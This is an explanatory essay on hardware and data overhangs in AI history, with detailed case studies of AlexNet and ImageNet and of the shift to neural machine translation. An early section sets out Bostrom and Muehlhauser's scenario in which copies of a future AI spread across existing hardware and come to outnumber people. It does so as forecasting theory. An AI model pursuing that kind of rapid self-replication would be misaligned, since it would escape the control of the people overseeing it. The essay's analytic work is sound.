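# Accumulated compute and data behind sudden advances in AI history

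## What an overhang is and how a historical case can be tested for one

In artificial intelligence, an overhang is a resource that already exists in quantity but nobody yet uses for AI, so a new method can draw on it at once. The resource is computing power in a hardware overhang, and recorded material such as text, images or program code in a data overhang. Writers on the future of AI developed the idea to explain how machines might one day improve very abruptly. It can also be applied to the past, because several sudden advances in AI seem to have drawn on chips or data first produced for other purposes.

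The best-known of these advances came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a program called AlexNet in a yearly contest for labelling photographs. AlexNet, which the team had trained on two consumer graphics cards made for video games, got about 16 percent of the images wrong. Every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had got at least 25 percent wrong, according to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts. AlexNet was a neural network, a type of program that was already decades old, and the labelled photographs had been available since 2009. Why did the advance come in 2012 rather than some years earlier or later?

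### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A network that labels photographs takes in each one as a list of numbers giving the colour of each dot. It multiplies these by its parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, and ends with a score for each possible label. A training program, not a person, sets the parameters. It feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction and repeats the process, often many millions of times.

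The collection of examples is the dataset. Researchers judge the finished network with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems and a rule for scoring the answers. The photograph contest was a benchmark. Benchmarks matter for history because, without the same test year after year, there is no trend to compare an advance with.

Nearly all the work of training is multiplication and addition. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. The total over a whole training run is the training compute. (A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) A chip that performs a trillion operations per second gets through about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a week. For a language model, a network that learns from text by predicting what comes next, a common rule of thumb is:

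training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out the corrections. Training a model with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a hundred weeks on the chip just described.

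A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip designed to draw video-game scenes by calculating the colours of many dots at the same time. It does thousands of simple sums side by side, whereas an ordinary processor does a few complicated things in quick succession. Training a neural network also consists mostly of sums that can run side by side, so hardware built for games can be used for it.

### The overhang model

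Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about "computing overhang" with Anna Salamon in 2012. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short version of the idea in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), while the software for general intelligence turns out to be extremely hard to write. When someone does write it, a huge amount of cheap hardware will already be available. Copies of the program could spread across the existing machines, and AIs might soon outnumber people.

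AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI is then expensive and rare for some time.

The size of the effect depends on the delay. If the computing power one dollar buys doubles every *T* years, and the software arrives *D* years after the hardware for it became affordable, the same money then buys 2^(*D*/*T*) times as much computing power as the software needs. With a doubling every two years and a delay of ten years, that is 32 times as much.

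Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts hardware in a wider frame. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, since a project can grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. So does the material people have already written down. A machine that could read well might become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. Bostrom calls this "content overhang", which is the same thing as a data overhang. A commenter on the summary points out that spare hardware and written material both give one-off gains, because a system can't use up the same stock twice.

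These arguments concern future machines of human-level intelligence, and their hardware side is mostly about running many copies of a finished system. The historical cases involve much narrower programs, for which training usually requires the most resources. Both follow the same order of events. Hardware or data builds up for unrelated reasons, then comes into use all at once when the one missing piece arrives. That piece can be a method, a tool, a belief or a budget.

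If an advance came from an overhang, the record should show that the stock of hardware or data sat unused for some time beforehand. The missing piece should have taken few resources to add once people knew what it was, since a piece that took many would itself explain much of the delay. Results should have jumped above the earlier trend, because years of accumulated hardware or data took effect together. Other groups should have followed quickly, at least where they had access to the same stock.

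Writers disagree about whether useful stocks really sit idle. In another comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reader asks why a human-level machine that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming that good. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers should already be using plenty of it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that any promising system would probably be running close to the limit of the hardware its developers could get, since they would otherwise be passing up available gains. Someone replying in the reading group suggests that the ability to use a resource might come all at once (perhaps weaker programs cannot read at all), but concedes that something other than the overhang must then explain the sudden ability.

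The objection seems strongest where developers already know that more data or hardware would help. If most of them doubt it, available data or hardware can go unused for years without anyone knowingly passing up a gain. This is one reason to count developers' beliefs among the possible missing pieces.

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short online post, argues that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways. It proposes that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition, there is an overhang if a rich company has so far trained only small models. A narrower definition is better for historical cases, one that requires that the hardware or data already exist and that AI not yet be using it. This separates whether chips exist from whether anyone is willing to pay for them, and much of the disagreement about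 these cases depends on that distinction.

### What an overhang looks like in practice

Chess illustrates how one might measure an overhang after the fact. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that the gain from modern chess algorithms over older ones is equivalent to two orders of magnitude in computing power, or ten years. (The two figures agree if computing power doubled about every eighteen months.) Chess programs of a given strength could therefore have appeared about ten years sooner if someone had known the later algorithms. This kind of estimate gives a counterfactual date, the earliest date at which the resources then available would have allowed an advance.

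AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports finding no good example outside AI in several hundred graphs of technical progress, taken from a database of 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. The search was for a clear upward trend, followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend line.

The closest case to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime as aircraft makers developed the jet engine, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed, though the record never quite returned to the pre-war trend. According to the article, record-breaking cars had little economic or strategic importance,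 and someone might have built a jet car earlier if more had been at stake.

This negative result bears only partly on the history of AI. The search looked for pauses imposed from outside, by a war or a ban, because it was meant to judge what a temporary halt to AI development might do. It deliberately excluded cases in which a field gets stuck for technical reasons until a new design gets it moving, and those are closer to what may have happened in AI. In fibre-optic cable, for example, most generations needed one significant design change, but the step from the third generation to the fourth needed three at once. That step came late, and growth after it was unusually rapid. A stuck field can therefore be missing more than one piece at a time. Sudden jumps in technology are also uncommon, according to the article, and follow accelerating growth more often than a pause, which is some reason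 to be careful about attributing every jump to an overhang.

### Other explanations

Rising budgets could produce the same jump. A project may use a hundred times more computing power than the one before it because chips have become cheaper or because someone decided to spend more. If higher spending explains the increase, the hardware had not been sitting unused, and the timing of the advance depended on when someone was willing to pay for it.

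In other cases, the data may have been created for AI research rather than already being available. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years working on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 contest, while others doubted its value, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Such a dataset is an investment in AI research, and a jump that follows looks more like a return on that investment than a lucky find. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though, since the same article says that ImageNet received little attention in its first couple of years.

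Another possibility is that there was no real jump, and results improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of people who noticed rose suddenly. AI Impacts found that even AlexNet did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, although that trend was based on only two years of contest results.

### Five questions for each case

These accounts lead to different expectations about facts that one can often look up. Five questions bring the differences out.

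1. Did the stock exist, and did it lie unused? Chip sales, release dates and earlier research papers can usually settle when a resource became available and who was working with it. It must also have been within reach: jet engines existed for years before anyone could buy one for a car. If someone made the resource for the project, or if all the leading groups were already using it heavily, the overhang model does not fit.

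2. What was missing? A technique that a small team could write down and test in a few months fits the model well. One that depended on a string of other recent inventions fits less well, since the advance could then not have come much sooner. If all that was missing was money, the budget account is the better one.

3. How large was the jump against the earlier trend? The usual measure is the discontinuity, the number of years of progress at the old rate that the jump is worth:

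   discontinuity in years = (gap between the new result and the trend's value for that date) / (yearly progress before the jump)

If error rates had been falling by two percentage points a year and the trend pointed to 24 percent, a result of 16 percent would be four years ahead of the trend. This estimate can change with the benchmark, how far back the data go and the scale. For example, a fall from 2 percent error to 1 percent is only one percentage point, but it halves the number of mistakes.

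4. Who paid for the resources? Training compute is roughly the money spent on hardware, times price-performance (the operations per second that one dollar buys), times the number of seconds the hardware runs, with some allowance for the time chips spend waiting for data. That makes it possible to split a rise into parts. If training compute grew a hundredfold in four years while price-performance doubled every two, cheaper chips account for a factor of 4, and the other factor of 25 must have come from more spending, longer runs or better use of the chips. With data, the matching question is who bore the cost of producing it, and for what purpose.

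5. How fast did others follow? The replication lag is the time from the first publication of a result to a comparable result by an independent group. A short lag fits an overhang, because a stock that is open to everyone lets anyone who learns the method use it. But it fits steady progress too, if the other groups were already close behind. A long lag may mean that the method was hard or the bill large, or only that one company owned the stock and kept it to itself.

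## Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet, 2006 to 2012

AlexNet needed fast chips and a very large set of labelled photographs. The video-game industry had developed the chips without neural networks in mind, and people had posted the photographs on the web for their own reasons, but Fei-Fei Li's group had to organise and pay for the labelling.

### Chips built for games

A three-dimensional game redraws the entire scene many times a second, so a GPU has many small execution units that each draw a different area of the screen. Nvidia introduced the GPU in 1999. Because players would pay for smoother, more detailed pictures, the company had a large market for highly parallel chips well before anyone wanted them for AI.

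At first, a programmer who wanted to use a graphics chip for anything other than graphics had to write the calculation as if it were a drawing job. This was awkward, but Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft trained neural networks to read documents on a graphics card in 2006. CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia announced late that year and released in 2007, removed this requirement. The programmer writes a kernel, a short program for a single execution unit, and the chip runs many copies of it at once on different pieces of the data. This suits neural network training.

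Few people seemed to want CUDA. Understanding AI recounts that investors disliked the expense, that Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008, and that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Gaming cards were widely sold during this time, but most were only ever used to render games.

In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford showed how to train large neural networks on graphics chips. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the results were better than he expected. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

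In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland trained networks on GPUs to read handwritten digits. Their later network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests, beginning in 2011. DanNet was the same general type of network as AlexNet, but Hsu (2025) notes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that these contests used smaller datasets and did not change the direction of computer vision.

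GPUs had appeared in the ImageNet contest before AlexNet. In 2011 the contest added a task in which programs also had to mark where the object was. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the University of Amsterdam team that won this task had trained part of its system on a GPU. That part was a support vector machine, a popular alternative to neural networks. Before 2012 researchers had used GPUs for speech, small images and other kinds of program, but no one had entered the contest with a large neural network trained on them.

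### Photographs and labels

As a doctoral student, Li had built Caltech 101, a dataset of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and checked the images herself over a few months. When she arrived at Princeton in 2007, she wanted a dataset that covered nearly every kind of object people commonly come across. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of about 140,000 words that groups synonyms and arranges concepts from general to specific. After she removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, about 22,000 categories remained.

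Her group then searched for pictures of each category by typing its synonyms into several image search engines, but an engine usually returned no more than a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added words from broader categories (searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Checking the results took the most time. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the millions of images they wanted. They cut this to two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks.

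Workers on the site saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Because workers made mistakes and sometimes disagreed, several of them voted on each picture. Some categories needed more votes than others, so a picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes and a picture of any cat far fewer. To set the number for each category, Li's group first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of its pictures, and used the results to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. An independent group later checked pictures from 80 categories and found that an average of 99.7 percent had the right label.

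By 2014 ImageNet contained over 14 million labelled images. The contest used a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest it was modelled on, had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories in 2010.

By 2008, researchers had collected far more photographs than AlexNet would use, but they lacked reliable labels for them. Tiny Images (2008) contained 80 million pictures that Antonio Torralba and colleagues had gathered from the web, also by searching for WordNet terms. This was more than five times as many as ImageNet, but each picture was only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked what it showed. Russakovsky and colleagues considered the dataset less suitable for testing algorithms because it contained so many errors.

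The photographs fit the definition of a data overhang well, but the labels do not, at least up to 2009, because Li's lab made them for AI research. She describes the lab's finances as precarious during the two years of work. Once the lab had published the labels, other researchers could use them without paying to make them.

I think ImageNet was an underused stock of data from 2009 to 2012, because a program that could learn more from the same images had a great deal to gain. Some groups were using it, since eleven teams entered the contest in 2010 and four in 2011. But their methods improved only slightly, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms.

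### How AlexNet worked

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. First, hand-written formulas measured features of a picture, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch. A support vector machine then learned which combinations of measurements matched each label. AlexNet learned both stages together, starting from the colour values of the pixels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters.

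The first five layers use convolution. A filter in the first layer is a grid of 11 by 11 pixels with three numbers for each pixel, one per colour, or 363 numbers in total. The program places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each colour value by the matching number in the filter, and adds up the results. A high total means the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The program then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture.

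The first layer has 96 of these filters. The second layer applies filters to the first layer's outputs, the third to the second's, and so on, so later layers can respond to more complicated shapes. Because each filter is applied across the whole picture, the network does not have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of it, and needs far fewer parameters. After some of the layers, a step called pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer, and the final one produces a score for each of the 1,000 labels.

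Each unit, or neuron, passes its total through a simple function before sending it to the next layer. The usual choice was an S-shaped curve, which becomes nearly flat when the total is large. On the flat part, a small change to a parameter hardly affects the output, so the training program makes only tiny corrections and learning is slow. AlexNet used rectified linear units instead:

f(x) = max(0, x)

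AlexNet used rectified linear units, which change a negative total input to zero and leave a positive one unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, a four-layer network with these units reached 25 percent training error six times faster than an equivalent network with the older S-shaped function. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older type of unit.

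The network's size also created a risk of overfitting, meaning that it could in effect memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels supplied only about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. The team used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

- Data augmentation makes extra examples out of the existing ones. The program cut random patches of 224 by 224 dots out of pictures that were 256 by 256, and also used their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although many of the new examples were nearly identical. The program also varied the colours slightly. An ordinary processor prepared these pictures while the graphics cards were busy with the previous batch, so they took almost no extra time.
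- Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons, on average, in two of the fully connected layers each time the network sees a training example. A neuron can't depend on particular other neurons being present, so training favours features that are useful in many combinations. All the neurons take part in the final test, with their outputs halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

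The last problem was memory, because the network was too big for the 3 gigabytes on one GTX 580 gaming card. Krizhevsky put half of the neurons on each of two cards. To save time, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Neurons in the third layer, for example, received input from both cards, while those in the fourth received it only from their own. A network with half as many filters, trained on one card, had an error rate only 1.2 percentage points higher, so one card would probably have been enough to win.

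Training took five to six days. This can be turned into a rough figure for training compute. The program uses each filter's parameters many times in one picture, so the sum has to start from the number of connections between neurons, which Krizhevsky and colleagues put at 630 million in their conference slides. With about six operations per connection for each image, and roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

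6 × 630 million × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This corresponds to an average speed of a little under a trillion operations per second for the two cards together.

### The result, and why there are two figures for it

Programs in the contest could suggest five labels for each picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five was the correct label. Allowing five labels avoided penalising a program for naming another object that was also in the picture.

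The Toronto team, which competed as SuperVision, submitted more than one version. In ImageNet's official 2012 results, the version trained only on the images the contest supplied had an error rate of 16.4 percent, and one that also used extra images from the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011 had 15.3 percent. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent. Krizhevsky and colleagues quote the 15.3 percent figure in the summary of their paper, which is probably why it appears so often. The 16.4 percent figure is better for comparisons with other entries because it comes from the supplied data alone.

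Both results average the predictions of several networks. A single network of the kind described above got 18.2 percent, and the average of five got 16.4 percent. One network took five to six days to train, so training five in turn would have occupied the same two cards for about four weeks, which is still very little hardware for such a large lead.

SuperVision also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to ImageNet's own analysis of the contest. When marking where the object was, its error with the supplied data was 34.2 percent, against 50.0 percent for the next team. Russakovsky and colleagues note that it won this task despite a weaker method for finding the object's position.

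### How far ahead of the trend was it?

The best ImageNet error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012. AI Impacts estimated that the 2012 result was 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how the error rate is expressed. It divided the latest progress by the earlier yearly rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed, a method described in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

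The plain error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so the 2012 result was 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Cutting the error rate by a percentage point is presumably harder when few errors are left, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with two other measures. The logarithm of the error rate treats every halving as an equal step, and one divided by the error rate gives still more weight to gains at low error. AI Impacts considered a straight-line trend in either measure more plausible than one in the error rate itself.

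| Measure | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Jump in years | AI Impacts' rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm (halvings of the error) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 | 6 |

The choice of scale doubles the estimate, but the short history is a bigger problem. There are only two earlier results, the minimum AI Impacts requires to calculate a jump, and they cover just one year of progress. The jump in the plain error rate would be about 1.5 years if the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better, and more than 6 years if it had done one point worse. AI Impacts says that the shape of the earlier trend is entirely ambiguous.

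The contest also changed from year to year. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to locate in a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, which are difficult to tell apart. This may have made the test harder. The Xerox team that won in 2011 returned in 2012 with a training method it described as about 2 percent better than its old one on the practice images, but its error rate rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent.

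Comparing results on the same images avoids this problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested a single network on the images from the 2010 contest and got 17.0 percent error. The best earlier results on those images were 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.7 percent in 2011. The same arithmetic gives a jump of about 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years. These figures are a little lower, but they come from one network rather than an average of five, and they still rest on a single year of earlier progress.

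AlexNet seems to have been several years ahead of the methods it competed with, though it is hard to be more exact. This was a modest jump by the standards of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of a well-established trend. If an overhang has built up for only a few years, one would expect a gain of about a few years.

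### What had been missing

AlexNet's algorithm was mostly old. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the method for working out the correction to each parameter. Yann LeCun used it to train convolutional networks that read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with his technology. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's eight layers and 60 million parameters.

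Some of AlexNet's techniques were newer. Rectified linear units had come into use for such networks only a few years before, and dropout was more recent still. The AlexNet paper reports that the network overfitted badly without dropout, and also without the random patches and mirror images. Each of these techniques takes only a few lines to describe, and a small team could test them quickly. They fit the overhang model's idea of a missing piece that takes little effort to add, but they also suggest that not every ingredient had been available for long.

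The software was more demanding. CUDA made the cards programmable, but someone still had to write fast convolution code for them. Krizhevsky was unusually good at this. Before he turned to ImageNet, he had written cuda-convnet and used it on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. He then extended it to run on more than one card, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He later offered code for GTX 580-class cards on his web page, so other researchers did not have to repeat all of this work.

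The labels had to come first. DanNet's success on smaller datasets suggests that a good network and a fast graphics card were not enough to produce an advance on this scale. A commenter on Understanding AI's article defends the sceptics on related grounds, saying that the components did not work very well separately and only the combination did. I find this persuasive as an account of the years before 2009, when nobody could have tried the combination on ImageNet.

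A lack of data and hardware is a less persuasive explanation for the three years that followed. The labels, the graphics cards and CUDA all existed by then, and Hinton had already told a large audience of researchers to buy the cards. Yet nobody entered a deep neural network in the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contest. Li recalled that most people in her field thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". But Ilya Sutskever believed they would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet.

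This willingness to try seems to have been the last thing missing. The attempt also needed Krizhevsky's code and a remedy for overfitting, but a few people at one university produced both with two gaming cards. Other groups had little reason to do the same work while they expected it to fail.

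## Translated documents and the switch to neural machine translation, 2014 to 2016

Two years after AlexNet, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained neural networks to translate English into French. Like AlexNet, these networks learned from examples that other people had paid to produce, in this case documents with human translations. Researchers had already been building translation programs from such documents since the late 1980s, and had collected as many as they could.

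### Parallel text

Parallel text is the same text in two languages, with each sentence matched to its translation. Institutions that work in several languages produce a lot of it. Canada's parliament publishes its debates, the Hansards, in English and French, and IBM researchers used them for the earliest statistical translation programs.

*Europarl* (Koehn, 2005) describes a similar collection made from the European Parliament's website, using debates from 1996 onwards. Downloading took several days per language because the site kept each speaker's words in a separate file, with roughly 80,000 files per language. Koehn then matched the topics and paragraphs across languages and paired sentences of similar length. The first release, in 2001, had just over 20 million words per language, and the second had about 30 million in each of 11 languages. A later version has 759 million tokens in 21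 languages, according to OPUS's *Europarl* page.

WMT, a yearly competition for translation programs, offered all its teams the same training text. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, list these French–English collections:

| Collection | Sentence pairs | English words |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ corpus (bilingual websites) | 22.5 million | 668 million |
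| United Nations documents | 12.9 million | 360 million |
| Common Crawl (a general crawl of the web) | 3.2 million | 81 million |
| Europarl | 2.0 million | 56 million |
| News Commentary | 0.2 million | 5 million |

That is about 41 million sentence pairs and 1.2 billion English words. Other languages had much less, and the German–English collections had about 4.5 million pairs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) put the company's private collections at 100 to 1,000 times the size of WMT's for the same pair of languages.

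Translated documents fit the overhang model better than ImageNet does in one respect, because parliaments and the United Nations paid translators for their own reasons and researchers only had to gather and match the results. But translation programs were already using this text, and Koehn had collected Europarl mainly for that purpose, so parallel text was not strictly a data overhang in 2014. It could still count as one in a looser sense if the older programs could learn only part of what the text contained and a better method could learn more from the same sentences.

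### Phrase-based translation and BLEU

The older method, phrase-based translation, first works out which words correspond in each sentence pair. It then collects matching phrases, where a phrase is any run of words, and estimates how likely each translation is. If "das Haus" occurs 100 times and matches "the house" 80 times, that translation gets a probability of 0.8. To translate a new sentence, the program searches through ways of dividing it into phrases, translating them and changing their order. A language model, which scores how likely a run of words is in the target language, helps the program choose fluent results.

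Koehn's language models covered only three words at a time. He gives this as one reason his systems did badly when translating into German, where the right ending for a word depends on the role of the whole noun phrase. The phrase table also stores similar phrases as separate entries, so seeing "the red house" many times does little to help the system translate "the red barn". But the method needed little computing power. Koehn trained 110 systems, one for each direction between his 11 languages, in about three weeks on 16 networked computers.

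Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much a program's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. *B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it lowers the score. Koehn's systems scored between 10.3 (Dutch to Finnish) and 40.2 (Spanish to French). A good translation can lose points by using different words from the human translator, so a score of 100 is not a realistic target.

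### The neural translators of 1997

Neural translation was already an old idea in 2014. *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) proposed a model that the online survey *Neural Network Models* describes as quite similar to later neural translation models. *A connectionist approach to machine translation* (Castano and Casacuberta, 1997) also described a small network trained to translate directly from one language to another, though on a simple, partly artificial task rather than real documents.

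According to the survey, researchers did not seriously pursue neural translation at the time because they lacked the computing power. This seems plausible. The Hansards already provided a good supply of text for at least one pair of languages, but training a network on millions of words was presumably impractical. The 1997 papers came ten years before Nvidia released CUDA.

### How the neural method works

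Sutskever's team used two networks, an encoder and a decoder, which they described in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Both were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running list of numbers called the state. At each word, the network calculates a new state from the old state and the word:

new state = *f*(old state, current word)

The team used a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, which has extra parameters that control how much of the old state to keep. After the last word of the English sentence, the encoder's state serves as a summary of the whole sentence. The decoder starts from this summary and gives every word in its French vocabulary a probability of coming first. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder, and repeats the process until the decoder produces an end marker. The probability of a complete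 translation is the product of these steps:

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

In training, the program adjusts the parameters of both networks to make the human translator's words more probable. Nobody has to build a phrase table or write rules for changing the word order.

On the English–French test from the 2014 WMT competition, the team got a BLEU score of 34.8 by combining five networks with 384 million parameters each, according to *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* (2020). When the team instead used the networks to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from a phrase-based system, the score was 36.5. The new method probably started out somewhat behind the best phrase-based systems, since Wu and colleagues list one that scored 37.0 on the same test. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence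 Learning* (2015), however, considered 34.8 a match for the best non-neural systems.

One weakness was that the encoder had to fit every sentence, however long, into a summary of the same size. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio offered a solution in 2014, which they called attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before the decoder chooses its next word, a small network gives each source word *t* a score *s*ₜ for how relevant it is at that moment. The program then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

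weight of word *t* = exp(*s*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*s*) over all source words)

The decoder receives the weighted average of the lists. If three source words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average comes mainly from the first word's list. Training sets the scoring network's parameters along with all the others. Attention later became the central part of the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

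Early systems also handled rare words poorly. The decoder scores its whole vocabulary at every step, which is slow when the vocabulary is large, so these systems left out most rare words. Rico Sennrich and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh addressed this by splitting words into smaller units. Their method starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The resulting vocabulary contains common words whole and builds rare words from smaller units.

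*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes a German–English neural system that correctly translated "choreographiertes" as "choreographed" by splitting it into three pieces, although the word was not in its training data. A phrase-based system left the word in German. The neural system also translated "einkesselte" ("closed in on") as "stabbed". Readers can overlook a mistake like that more easily than an untranslated German word.

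The Edinburgh group also found a way to train translation networks on text in a single language. Phrase-based systems had long used such text for their language models, and WMT supplied 2.7 billion words of English news in 2015. But the encoder and decoder needed sentence pairs, which back-translation creates. To train an English-to-German system, researchers use a German-to-English system to translate real German sentences. The machine-made English becomes the input and the real German the correct answer, so the network still learns to produce German from human-written sentences. Sennrich and colleagues' *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016) reports gains of 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points over the group's baseline systems from back-translation and two other additions.

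### What each method gained from more text

Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system on the same English–Spanish text, starting with 1/1024 of it and doubling the amount until they were using all 385.7 million English words.

| English words in the training text | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

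"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" reports that neural translation overtook statistical translation at about 15 million words of training text. With the smallest amount of text, the neural system turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. Its translations became respectable with 1/64 of the full text, or about 6 million words.

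Over the last four doublings of parallel text, the neural system gained 5.4 points and the phrase-based system 3.7. At its own rate, the phrase-based system would need nearly three more doublings, or between seven and eight times as much text, to match the neural system's score. This is a rough measure of how much more efficiently the neural system used the same data.

But the comparison leaves out the language model, trained on extra text in the target language, that phrase-based systems normally had. When Koehn and Knowles gave theirs one trained on 2 billion words of Spanish, it scored 30.4, only 0.7 points behind the neural system. The neural system had no extra Spanish text, and might have widened its lead if it had used some through back-translation. The crossing point is also uncertain, since it comes from one pair of languages and mostly default settings. A neural system adjusted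 for small amounts of data might have overtaken with less data.

Even so, the results help explain why translated documents that researchers had used for two decades could suddenly seem more valuable. Someone working with a few million words had good reason to prefer the phrase-based method. Europarl's first release, in 2001, already had slightly more text than neural translation needed to outperform that method, but nobody then had attention, subword units or programmable graphics chips.

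### The WMT competitions

At WMT, people compare the systems' translations. In 2016, researchers from 33 groups ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time, which produced about 570,000 comparisons between pairs of systems. The organisers treat systems as tied when the rankings do not reliably show which is better.

The University of Montreal entered a neural system in five of the ten translation directions in 2015. It tied for first place from English to German, but it was only in the third group of systems from German to English and came tenth from Finnish to English. In *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15*, Jean, Firat and colleagues (2015) claimed only that their results were comparable to the best on a few tasks.

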